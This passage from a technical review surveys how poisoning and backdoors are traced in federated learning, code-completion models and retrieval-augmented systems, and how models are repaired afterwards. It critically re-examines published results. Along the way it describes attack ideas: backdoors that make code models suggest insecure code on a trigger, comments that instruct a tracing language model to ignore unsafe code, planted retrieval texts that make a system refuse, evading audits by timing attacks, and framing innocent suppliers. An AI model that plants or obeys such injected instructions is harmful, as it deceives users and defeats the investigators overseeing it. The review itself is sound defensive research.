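where $t$ runs over the saved rounds in which the client took part, $\eta_t$ is the step size, $w_t$ is the model and $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's update. This is TracIn with a client's whole update in place of one example's training step. The score is positive if the updates tended to make the wrong answer more likely. In the experiments, Jia and colleagues scaled every update to length one so that a few large updates wouldn't dominate.

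The server then calculates another score, $s'_i$, for an unrelated input with the same label $y$, which can be random noise. A client with many bird images pushes the model towards "bird" for both the noise and the truck, so both of its scores are high. A malicious client has a high $s_i$ but a low $s'_i$, and other honest clients have low values for both.

The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores, using a clustering program that doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. It sets aside every group whose average $s_i$ is zero or less. For each remaining group, it divides the average $s'_i$ by the average $s_i$, and flags the group as a source of poison if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups combined.

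Suppose 20 malicious clients each have $s = 8$ and $s' = 1$, and ten honest clients with many birds have $s = 6$ and $s' = 9$. The combined ratio is

$$\frac{20 \times 1 + 10 \times 9}{20 \times 8 + 10 \times 6} = \frac{110}{220} = 0.5$$

The malicious group's ratio is 0.125, so the server accuses it. The honest group's is 1.5, so the server clears it.

The combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group's ratio is always at or below it. The method therefore flags someone as an attacker whenever any group has a positive average $s_i$, even if nobody has attacked. Jia and colleagues propose checking first whether an attack caused the error. If $s'/s$ is between 0.2 and 5 for every suspicious group, the server treats the error as ordinary. This check correctly classified 48 of 50 errors caused by an attack and 49 of 50 ordinary errors.

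### What the guarantee assumes

Jia and colleagues prove that a malicious client's $s_i$ is at least as high as that of an honest client without many examples of the target class, and that its $s'_i - s_i$ is no higher than any honest client's. The proof makes several assumptions:

- In every saved round, applying only a malicious client's update would leave the loss on the attacked input no higher, and the loss on the unrelated input no lower, than applying only an honest client's update.
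- Each loss changes linearly over the distance of one update.
- Every client takes part in every saved round.
- The unrelated input is a genuine example of class $y$, not noise.

If the loss is linear, an update changes it by the dot product in the formula for $s_i$. Summing the assumed inequalities over the rounds then gives the result almost immediately, so the first assumption already contains most of the guarantee. The theorem compares only individual scores and allows them to be equal, so it doesn't show that the clustering program will separate the clients.

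A corollary extends the result to the ratio the server uses: $s'/s$ is no higher for a malicious client than for an honest one if both have a positive $s$. This can fail when both values of $s'$ are negative. For example, a malicious client with $s = 10$ and $s' = -1$ has a ratio of −0.1, while an honest client with $s = 1$ and $s' = -0.5$ has a lower ratio of −0.5, although their scores satisfy the inequalities in the proof. The honest clients the ratio is meant to protect should have a high $s'$, so the corollary holds in the case that matters most.

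### Results on five datasets

The experiments used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, MNIST, a collection of tweets and a set of fruit photographs. There were 100 clients, or 40 for the fruit photographs, and 20% were malicious. Two of the three attacks planted backdoors, one of them with updates calculated to escape defences during training. The third, the edge attack, mislabelled unusual inputs, such as unripe bananas labelled as cucumbers.

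FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack. Its worst result was for the edge attack on the fruit dataset, where it missed one of eight malicious clients and accused one of 32 honest ones. A version that used only $s_i$ accused at least 10% of the honest clients in 13 of the 15 combinations, which shows how much the unrelated input helps. Jia and colleagues picked only one misclassified input for each dataset, so these results are less reliable than they look.

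FLForensics also worked fairly well under harder conditions on CIFAR-10. It missed 5% of the malicious clients when they made up 40% of all clients, and 15% when the clients' data differed more than usual. In a clean-label attack, it found all the malicious clients but wrongly flagged five of the 80 honest ones. It doesn't work for indiscriminate attacks, because the misclassified input is then no more closely tied to the attack than the unrelated one.

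Uneven data can cause tracing errors in ordinary training too. Jia and colleagues poisoned 10% of an unbalanced set of 20,431 CIFAR-10 images, with a common class as the target. Shan and colleagues' clustering method found all the poison but also flagged 18.9% of the clean images, so only about 37% of the images it flagged were poisoned. A version of FLForensics that treated each image as a client flagged 0.8% of the clean images, and about 93% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

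The server needs 15 gigabytes to store 150 rounds of updates for CIFAR-10, where each update takes about one megabyte. Storage grows in proportion to the size of the model, so a model with a billion parameters would need about 60 terabytes for the same number of clients and rounds. The saved updates are also a privacy risk, since someone who broke into the server after training could use them to learn about the clients' data.

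### Clients that try to avoid detection

Malicious clients can attack less often or use a weaker trigger. The table shows how this affected one of the backdoors on CIFAR-10, with 20 malicious and 80 honest clients.

| Version of the attack | Attack success | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Every fifth round | 73.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Every tenth round | 11.6% | 0 | 10 |
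| Each round with 20% probability | 20.0% | 7 | 1 |
| Trigger in a random position | 10.2% | 6 | 0 |
| White trigger of 2 by 2 pixels | 0.1% | 20 | 10 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade the method only by making the attack ineffective. But the method missed about a third of the clients behind an attack that still succeeded 20% of the time. With the smallest trigger, it flagged ten honest clients and none of the malicious ones. About ten clients together held roughly half of the target-class images, so the ten flagged clients may be the ones the unrelated input was supposed to protect.

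The tests also leave out an attacker who knows which rounds the server saves. If the server saves every tenth round, malicious clients could behave honestly in those rounds and attack in the other nine, leaving no poisoned updates in the record. The guarantee wouldn't apply, because it assumes that they attack in the saved rounds. The tests with attacks every five or ten rounds don't cover this case. Such attacks coincide with either all the saved rounds or none, and the server caught every malicious client, so they must have coincided with all of them. A server could make this evasion harder by choosing the saved rounds at random and keeping them secret.

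## Tracing backdoored code completions to training files

The methods in the last three sections work from a model's parameters or gradients. Gao and colleagues developed CodeTracer for companies that have kept their training files but no gradients. It takes unsafe code that a programming assistant has suggested and searches the training files for code that does the same thing. In tests it missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, but most of the files it flagged were usually clean. A match shows that a file resembles the unsafe code, but doesn't establish that the model learned the code from it.

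### Backdoors in code completion

A code completion model suggests how to continue a program the user has started. Companies often make one by fine-tuning an existing language model on public code. An attacker can publish poisoned files and make them look popular, so that companies are likely to collect them. Training on these files makes the model suggest insecure code whenever a trigger, such as a particular comment, appears in the user's program.

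Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of insecure code. One builds a web page without neutralising harmful input, one connects to a server without checking its identity, and one opens a service to every network the computer is on. Their eight main attacks differ mostly in whether and how they hide this code from reviewers and scanning programs. Some plant it openly, while others disguise it to look harmless while doing the same thing. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, missed 47% to 100% of the poisoned files in the web-page case.

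The clean data consisted of 80,000 Python files from popular GitHub repositories. Most attacks added 20 poisoned files, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. One attack made seven versions of each file, so it added 140. The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen, an older family of code models from Salesforce, and the attacks then made the models produce the insecure code in 17% to 89% of attempts.

### Three stages

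The search starts from one reported completion and the program that prompted it.

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads both and writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, called a fingerprint. It names the type of flaw, lists other ways to write or disguise it, and quotes the unsafe lines.
2. A code encoder, which turns code into a list of numbers so that similar code gets similar lists, compares the quoted lines with every training file. CodeTracer keeps the 500 most similar files.
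3. The language model compares the fingerprint with each of these files separately and answers yes or no to whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour. CodeTracer accuses every file that gets a yes.

In the second stage, CodeTracer splits each file $d$ into its functions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and scores the file by its best match with the quoted lines $c$:

$$H(c, d) = \max_i\; \cos\bigl(f(c), f(d_i)\bigr)$$

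where $f$ is the encoder. The maximum matters because the planted code is often a small part of a long file. Suppose a poisoned file has ten functions, one with a similarity of 0.9 and nine with 0.2. Its average is 0.27, so a clean file whose functions all score 0.4 would rank above it. By best match, the poisoned file wins by 0.9 to 0.4.

CodeTracer needed all three stages. In the web-page case, it missed 31% to 51% of the poison without the fingerprint, and 40% to 95% when it compared files as ordinary text instead of using the code encoder. It missed 40% to 85% when a clustering program that sorted files by similarity replaced the final yes-or-no questions.

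A trace took 47 seconds and cost $0.33, less than a tenth of a cent for each file on the shortlist. A company with long files might pay more. An open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, worked nearly as well as GPT-4.1, missing at most 4%.

### Results against older methods

CodeTracer missed between 0% and 3% of the poisoned files in all 24 combinations of attack and insecure code. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned models without the files it flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time.

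The 2022 clustering method missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. Gao and colleagues say that these files don't form a separate cluster because the planted code is designed to look harmless. They also tested a method that gives a language model all the candidate files at once, and say it fails because it can't single out the responsible ones. To make sure the older methods were implemented correctly, they used the official code and checked that it reproduced published results.

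The clustering method may have failed because of the form of the data. A classifier gives one answer per image, whereas a code model predicts every token in a file, so a few planted lines may barely affect a gradient that covers all the tokens. The rarity of the poison can't be the main reason, because the method had earlier found nearly all of five poisoned images among 50,000.

The comparison may also be unfair to the original clustering method. In these tests, a clustering trace took 86 seconds and cost $0.34, about the same as CodeTracer. The original doesn't use a paid language model, and it took 11 minutes on 50,000 small images, so the version Gao and colleagues ran had probably been heavily adapted for code. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how well gradients and unlearning would work on a code model.

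### Forty false accusations among 80,000 files

The main results give CodeTracer's false positive rate as 0.00 in every test. An appendix gives the counts behind that figure, which range from 25 to 72 clean files accused per trace. For the simplest attack in the web-page case, the count was 40. That is 0.05% of the clean files, which rounds to zero, but only 20 files were poisoned. With 1% of those missed, precision is

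$$\frac{19.8}{19.8 + 40} \approx 33\%$$

The next table repeats the calculation for other tests.

| Method and test | Poisoned files found | Clean files accused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTracer, simplest attack | 19.8 of 20 | 40 | 33% |
| CodeTracer, highest precision with 20 poisoned files | 19.8 of 20 | 25 | 44% |
| CodeTracer, lowest precision with 20 poisoned files | 20 of 20 | 72 | 22% |
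| CodeTracer, highest precision with 140 poisoned files | 137 of 140 | 28 | 83% |
| Clustering, simplest attack | 7.4 of 20 | 163 | 4% |

The lowest CodeTracer figure is slightly uncertain because the published accuracy for that test implies 92 errors instead of 72. The difference of 20 equals the number of poisoned files, so someone may have left the correctly identified ones out of the total.

The false positive rate would be low however the language model performed in the final stage, because CodeTracer can flag only the 500 files on its shortlist. Even if the model flagged them all, the rate would be 0.6%. The false positive rate within the shortlist is more informative. If the shortlist contained all 20 poisoned files, the model wrongly flagged 40 of the 480 clean ones, or about 8%.

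Gao and colleagues don't describe the clean files that CodeTracer flagged. Some may contain exactly the behaviour in the fingerprint. Programmers sometimes turn off a server identity check without bad intent, and 80,000 real files probably include some where this happens. The language model would be correct to classify such a file as a match, even though nobody planted it.

A person can read 60 files, so a trace with 33% precision is still useful as a list of leads. It is also much better than the shortlist, where only 4% of the files are poison.

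### A larger dataset and a longer shortlist

Gao and colleagues repeated the web-page test with 8 million clean files and the same number of poisoned files as before. CodeTracer again missed at most 2% of the poisoned files. They again report a false positive rate of 0.00, but this time without counts. With 20 poisoned files and a shortlist of 500, precision could be as low as 4% and the false positive rate would still round to 0.00.

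The low miss rate is also hard to reconcile with another of their tests. On the original 80,000 files, cutting the shortlist from 500 to 250 raised the miss rate from 0–3% to 5–9%, so about one poisoned file in twenty seems to have ranked between 251st and 500th. With a hundred times as many clean files of the same kind, such a file would rank around 25,000th or lower and would not reach the final stage. Either the added files were less similar to the unsafe code, or the larger test used a longer shortlist.

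The length of the shortlist also limits how much poison a trace can find. In another test, the researchers planted up to 320 files, or 2,240 for the attack that makes seven versions of each, and report that accuracy stayed high. A shortlist of 500 can hold at most 22% of 2,240 files. If they didn't lengthen it, CodeTracer missed most of the poison, but this would barely lower overall accuracy because nearly all the files are clean. An investigator, who doesn't know how many files the attacker planted, should extend the shortlist if most of the files on it are poisoned.

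### Attackers who know about CodeTracer

In the web-page case, the researchers also tested two attacks designed to escape the trace. One pads the planted functions with irrelevant code to make them look less like the quoted lines, and CodeTracer missed 5% of those files. The other adds comments with instructions for the language model to ignore the unsafe code, and CodeTracer missed 2% of those.

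Gao and colleagues argue that padding fails because CodeTracer scores each function separately, so unrelated code elsewhere in a file can't weaken the match. But in their test, they put the padding in the same function as the unsafe code, where it does affect the score. The encoder seems to have been robust to this particular padding. The test did not cover an attacker who uses a copy of the encoder, which is public, to try many kinds of padding and keep whatever lowers the score most.

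In a third test, several functions were unsafe only when combined. CodeTracer missed 2% of the files, while the clustering method missed 41%.

### What a match establishes

CodeTracer reads the completion and the training files but does not examine the model, so it would flag the same file even if the model had never trained on it. To show that a file caused the completion, an investigator would have to show that the model would have behaved differently if it had not trained on that file.

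The fine-tuning runs without the flagged files provide some evidence of this kind. They show that the backdoor depended on files in the flagged set, but not which ones. The clean files in that set presumably did not contribute.

Gao and colleagues' experiment with four simultaneous backdoors doesn't show whether CodeTracer can distinguish the files that caused an attack from similar files that didn't. They triggered one backdoor and counted only that attack's files as responsible. CodeTracer missed at most 2% of those files, with a false positive rate of 0.00. But flagging all 60 files from the other three attacks would have added only about 0.07 percentage points to that rate, which would still round to 0.00. CodeTracer may well have flagged all 80 files, because the four attacks planted the same unsafe behaviour in different disguises, and its final stage is instructed to judge by behaviour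 and ignore minor differences in names and formatting.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that retrieves training examples it represents similarly to its own output. The paper states that this similarity is not a claim about influence, because measuring influence would require estimating the effect of retraining. CodeTracer's results are even less directly connected to the code-completion model, because CodeTracer's encoder is a separate network.

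The training examples that most resemble a model's output can differ widely from those estimated to have influenced it most. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that an ordinary text search was better than the best gradient method at finding training passages that state a given fact. It concludes that the passages stating a fact are not always the ones that influence the model's answer, though the two aligned more closely as models improved. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, some of them trained on coding problems, and found almost no correlation between the rankings from gradients and those from text encoders. One ranking therefore can't substitute for the other, but the comparison doesn't show which is more accurate, since gradient scores are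 also only estimates.

When a completion comes from a backdoor, its resemblance to training files can still be strong evidence of where the model learned it. If the completion contains an odd disguise that appears in 20 training files and nowhere else, the model almost certainly learned it from them. The inference is much weaker for common bad coding habits, which the model may have learned before fine-tuning, from files the company never had. Gao and colleagues assume that the original model is clean and that a backdoor caused the reported completion. If those assumptions are wrong, CodeTracer could identify fine-tuning files as the source merely because they contain the same habit.

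### Retrieval systems, where removal is cheap

Causation is easier to test when a language model retrieves texts when it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds the few texts in a database (often five) that best match the user's question and gives them to the model before it answers. An attacker can plant texts in the database that lead to a false answer. These texts don't change the model's parameters, so an investigator can delete one and ask the question again within seconds to see whether the answer changes.

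*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which uses a language model to check whether each retrieved text pushes towards the reported wrong answer. It removes the flagged texts, retrieves replacements and repeats the check until five texts pass. In tests with three attacks on three sets of questions, it missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones it examined.

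RAGForensics's designers also use removal to decide whether there was an attack. They delete the accused texts and repeat the question, and if the wrong answer returns, they conclude that an attack did not cause it. That conclusion holds only if the method has found all the texts that matter. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), an overlapping group, tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. Instructions in the planted texts misled the language model, and RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of those texts on two sets of questions. After the removals, the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time across five sets of questions, and in those cases the designers' check would have wrongly ruled out an attack.

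The same paper introduces RAGOrigin, which relies less on having a language model judge a text. It ranks the database by similarity to the question and has the system answer again using only the first five texts, then only the next five, and so on. It stops when half of the batches tried so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If only the first batch reproduces it, the search ends after ten texts.

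RAGOrigin then gives each of these texts three scores:

- how similar the text is to the question, according to the retrieval program
- how easily a second language model can predict the question after reading the text
- how probable that model finds the wrong answer after reading the text

The method puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, divides the texts into two clusters and flags the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned. Only the third score measures an effect on the answer, and it uses a stand-in model. But the batch tests use the real system, as does the repeat query after the flagged texts are removed.

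Against nine attacks on five sets of questions, RAGOrigin missed less than 1% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones. After the flagged texts were removed, no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. A trace took about two seconds, and the method worked about as well on a database of 16.7 million texts.

These false positive rates appear to count only the texts that reached the scoring stage, so they are not directly comparable with CodeTracer's. The published figures imply that a fifth to a half of those texts were poison, so precision would be about 90% or higher even if 3% of the clean ones were wrongly flagged. The comparable rate for CodeTracer is 8%, the share of clean files on its shortlist that were wrongly flagged, and only one file in 25 on that shortlist was poison.

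When Gao and colleagues tried RAGOrigin on poisoned training files, it missed 46% to 94% of them. A fine-tuned model doesn't look up its training files when it answers, so RAGOrigin has no retrieval step to replay.

Removing one text at a time can mislead even in a retrieval system, just as removing one data owner can when another holds the same poison. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out that testing each text alone can miss texts that produce an answer only together. If one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie. An investigator can avoid both problems by testing every combination of texts. Five retrieved texts have 32 combinations, which take about 42 seconds to test at the 1.3 seconds per answer measured for RAGOrigin's test system. For a code model, each combination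 of suspected files would need its own fine-tuning run, and 60 files have more than $10^{18}$ combinations.

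## Assigning blame and repairing the model after a trace

A trace produces a list of suspicious training examples, but that isn't enough to accuse anyone or repair the model. Poisoned data may come from someone other than the recorded supplier, and a natural pattern can look exactly like a planted one. Deleting the listed examples and retraining can leave a backdoor working even when the list contains 80% of the poisoned examples. Repairs that are faster than retraining are even less reliable, and in a 2024 test of eight, none worked against every attack.

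### From examples to a source

Training data often passes through several collectors, labellers and brokers before it reaches the developer. Shan and colleagues therefore rely on provenance records, which log where each example came from and who handled it.

Suppose nearly all the flagged images came from one vendor. The vendor may have planted them, or bought them from a broker without checking. An intruder may also have added them to the vendor's files, or to the developer's copy under the vendor's name. The trace gives the same result in all four cases. If the vendor signed a digital fingerprint of the files on delivery, the developer can at least tell whether its own copy changed afterwards. Shan and colleagues say the records must be accurate and tamper-resistant before anyone can assign responsibility, and they call this an open problem.

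They also argue that tracing deters attackers, who may get past many defences but are held accountable if a single trace succeeds. Tracing can deter them only if the records identify a person. For the lapsed web domains in the opening section, the record may be just a web address and a download date, and the buyer may have registered the domain under a false name.

### Events made to incriminate someone

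In computer security, a false flag is a clue that an attacker leaves to make someone else look responsible. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) describes hacking groups that copy other groups' signatures for this purpose. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could similarly craft a misclassification event that their method would trace to an innocent data provider.

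A supplier's rival could try to frame that supplier by altering a photograph until the model misclassifies it and represents it much like the supplier's images. A tracing method that compares gradients might then rank those harmless images among the likely causes of the error. Shan and colleagues expect this to be harder than an ordinary evasion attack, because the attacker has to mislead the trace as well as the model and needs access to the training data. They left the question to future work, and the evasion attacks in their tests were not designed to frame anyone.

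Most tracing research assumes that users report errors honestly. Gao and colleagues make this assumption and list nine earlier papers that do the same, including those on the clustering method, FLForensics and RAGForensics. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), which traces false answers to passages within retrieved texts, also makes it. Rose and colleagues do too, although they acknowledge that a malicious client could incriminate a data owner or overwhelm the service with reports.

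Shan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision. Rose and colleagues suggest cryptographic commitments, and Arc, an auditing system that Lycklama and colleagues built, shows how these can work. After training, Arc issues a receipt that ties the model to its training data. When a client requests a prediction, Arc extends the receipt to cover the input and the prediction. An audit goes ahead only if the data, model and prediction match the receipt, so a client can't demand an audit of a prediction the model never made. Arc also identifies any party that deliberately interrupts an audit.

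The receipt doesn't show that nobody altered the input to fool the model. The altered photograph in the example would get a valid receipt, because the model did misclassify it. A person might notice the alteration, but evasion attacks often make changes too small to see.

### Planted pattern or natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the training data alone can't show whether someone planted a pattern. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained model more likely to classify them as cats. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, so there is no general reason to treat them as an attack. Natural patterns can also work as triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model classify it as a tennis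 ball, even though nobody planted tennis balls in ImageNet to create a backdoor.

This is a problem for any detector that uses only the data. Two datasets can be identical even if an attacker added the cats in hats to one and owners simply photographed their cats that way for the other. The detector must give the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

Every defence therefore needs an assumption about the clean data or the attack. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations. Others assume that the trigger is small, although a trigger such as a hat can be large. Levine and Feizi's partition vote assumes that the model can be accurate using only features that occur in more examples than the attacker controls. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because many useful features are rare.

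They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is any property that an input either has or lacks. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on inputs with the feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it, with a higher output meaning more confidence in the training label. The feature's strength is the effect of one more such example:

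$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Suppose the attacker planted $p$ examples, and the defender trains many models on random subsets that each contain a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that at $k = \alpha p$ the trigger is stronger, by some fixed margin, than any other feature that occurs in $p$ examples. They reason that a trigger has little effect with no planted examples and a large effect with all $p$, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere between. If another feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the weaker one first.

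To apply this to CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the poisoned data and estimated how much each training image affects the output on every other. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another, deleted the highest-scoring 10% of the dataset and retrained. Across eight backdoor set-ups, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 11–76% to 83–85% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defence did slightly better in six set-ups, but in one of the others it reached only 71% on images with the trigger.

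In one set-up, the assumption failed at first. The attacker had planted 2,500 images, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250. The backdoor already worked fully with that many, so one more image made no difference. The measured strength was close to zero until Khaddaj and colleagues switched to subsets of 30%, with about 750 planted images each. Their argument guarantees a steep rise somewhere between 0 and $p$, but not necessarily at the point they measure. An investigator who doesn't know how much poison there is may have to try several subset sizes.

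Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset helps to find it but doesn't show intent. In a clean dataset, the strongest feature might be a tennis ball, and the method would still delete a fixed share of the images. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. For example, it would be suspicious if one account had uploaded every image of a cat in a hat within a single week.

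### What each investigator can establish

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a process for investigating AI incidents that starts from what the investigator can access. In its invented example, a financial firm uses another company's language model as an adviser. Three parties investigate after the model starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product.

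| Investigator | Evidence available | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights and training data | Poisoned fine-tuning examples are linked to the steering | High |
| Financial firm | Logs, prompts and retrieved documents | A suspicious document doesn't reproduce the steering by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Inputs and outputs | The advice was systematically harmful, but the cause could be the model or its inputs | Low |

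Only the provider could use the clustering and gradient methods in this report. The firm could trace poison in its own retrieval database, because RAGForensics needs no access to the model's weights. CodeTracer doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because it needs the training files but not the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that access is often partial and treat their categories as a rough guide.

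The regulator also can't be sure it is examining the right model, because the provider may have updated it since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each output to the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents. Arc's receipts provide part of this record for the systems it covers.

They also rank the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of a processor's memory may last less than a single request, and the exact text the model received is lost unless someone logged it. Training data lasts longest and is often the best evidence of poisoning. Usually only the developer has it, so the people harmed are often the least able to find the cause.

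"High" confidence seems generous for the provider's finding. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for attributing behaviour to training data give indications, not automatic proof. Some of the gradient methods described earlier did little better than chance at finding backdoor examples in language models. Access to the weights and data can support a strong conclusion only if the method is reliable. The process is a first proposal, and nobody has yet evaluated it across multiple real investigations.

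### Retraining without the traced examples

The simplest repair is to delete the flagged examples and retrain the model, but any poison the trace missed can restore the attack.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, measured how much of the poison a developer has to find. In their backdoor test on CIFAR-10, they turned 0.3% of the pixels white in 500 training images (1% of the total) and labelled them all as one class. Retraining failed to remove the harm even when the developer identified 80% of the altered images, which would leave about 100 in the data.

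Goel and colleagues chose the identified images at random. Tracing by clustering tends to miss the least effective poison, so the poison it misses may do less harm than the same amount left in at random.

An attacker can also exploit the deletion. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack that adds two sets of points whose effects largely cancel, so the model at first behaves almost normally. The attacker then asks the developer to remove one set, for instance under a privacy law, and the other takes effect. A false-flag report might have the same effect if the trace led the developer to delete the same set.

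### Finding the rest from a few verified examples

If a trace has found only some of the poisoned examples, those can help find the rest. Goel and colleagues suggest this approach but warn that it may be impossible when few examples are known and the changes to high-dimensional data are subtle. SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, compares images using a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, instead of fitting a detector to the few known examples.

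For CIFAR-10, SAGE needs only 22 verified examples: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images. Its network learns to place images of the same class close together, by predicting each image's label from the labels of similar images. SAGE then uses the same rule to predict whether an image is poisoned:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

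Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant $\tau$ sets how much more weight the closest matches get. SAGE removes the image if $\hat{g}_i$ is at least 0.5.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. Its score is 0.83 with $\tau = 13$, so SAGE removes it, but only 0.22 with $\tau = 3.5$, so SAGE keeps it. The appendix gives both values of $\tau$ for what appear to be the same settings, so anyone reproducing the method would need to check which one the experiments used.

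Han and colleagues first tested three clean-label attacks on single target images, each using 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total, for a precision of 49% to 65%. The clean-up reduced the attacks' success rate from 15% to 100%, depending on the attack and its strength, to at most 5%. A competing defence, EPIC, was nearly as effective but discarded 9,000 to 20,000 images.

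For one of the attacks, accuracy fell by about five percentage points. Deep K-NN removed only about 200 images in the same test and accuracy fell just as much, so the deletions are probably not the main reason. The defended and undefended models may have differed in some other way.

SAGE worked less well against clean-label backdoors. It cut the success rate of the Narcissus attack from 91% to 13%, but three other attacks still succeeded 27% to 46% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only about half of the poison, although the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

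The verified clean images need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random from the whole dataset, SAGE removed roughly eight to ten times as many clean images. They did not test what happens if a verified "clean" image is poisoned, which is a real risk because professional annotators often miss clean-label poison. They also did not test an attacker who makes the poisoned images less alike. Each such image might be less effective, but it would also be less similar to the two verified poisoned images.

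### Removing poison without retraining

Retraining a large model is expensive, so a developer may prefer to make the existing one unlearn the poisoned points. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned points and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. They tested the methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on film reviews.

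Four of the methods train the model further on the clean data. One updates the whole network, another updates it with added noise, a third updates only the last layers, and the fourth retrains the last layers from scratch. Gradient ascent reverses the training steps on the poisoned points, and NegGrad+ combines this with training on clean data. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on clean data and differ from them on the poisoned points. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the poisoned points than for other examples.

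The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after an indiscriminate attack with 1,250 poisoned images, or 2.5% of the data.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned | 69.6% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% |
| Further training on clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10.0% |

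After the indiscriminate attack, further training on clean data recovered 87% of the lost accuracy. SCRUB did nearly as well, although the paper's text describes it as failing completely against indiscriminate attacks. Further training usually failed against the targeted attack, Witches' Brew. Gradient ascent reduced the model's accuracy to chance after the indiscriminate attack but helped against Witches' Brew. It did not produce a similar improvement on GPT-2.

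Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a test for traces of the poison that don't affect accuracy. They added random noise $\xi$ to some training images and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they calculated

$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

for each image, where $\epsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $g$ shows how the loss changes with each pixel of the original image. If the model had never seen the noise, $I$ would average zero, so a positive average means that some influence remains. None of the eight methods removed this influence completely, although most of them did well on a standard test that looks only at the model's loss on the deleted examples.

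The MNIST backdoor suggests why further training on clean data can fail to repair a poisoned model. In a linear classifier, the gradient for a pixel's weight is proportional to the pixel's brightness. Clean digits are nearly always blank where the trigger goes, so they hardly change the weights the trigger uses. Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar effect in a linear regression, where the change needed to undo the poison was nearly at right angles to the direction of clean training. They also found that poison moves a model further than random clean examples do, so undoing it takes more steps. They checked both explanations only on linear models.

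Later results are also mixed. In the *MUBox* tests with flipped labels on CIFAR-10, a method that pushes many parameters towards zero best balanced accuracy and forgetting. Another method preserved accuracy when it unlearned 2,500 examples, but not when it unlearned 5,000.

SSD is the most promising option when the trace is incomplete. Goel and colleagues found that it removed their backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poison, probably because all the poisoned images share a trigger and so depend on the same parameters. But it reduced overall accuracy, and it failed completely when the attacker had swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. Schoepf and Foster developed a version that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. These methods still need a trace to supply the first poisoned examples. In *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons*, Li,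 Li and colleagues tried to start from a single poisoned test input, but found that even an advanced influence function could not reliably identify the training data responsible.
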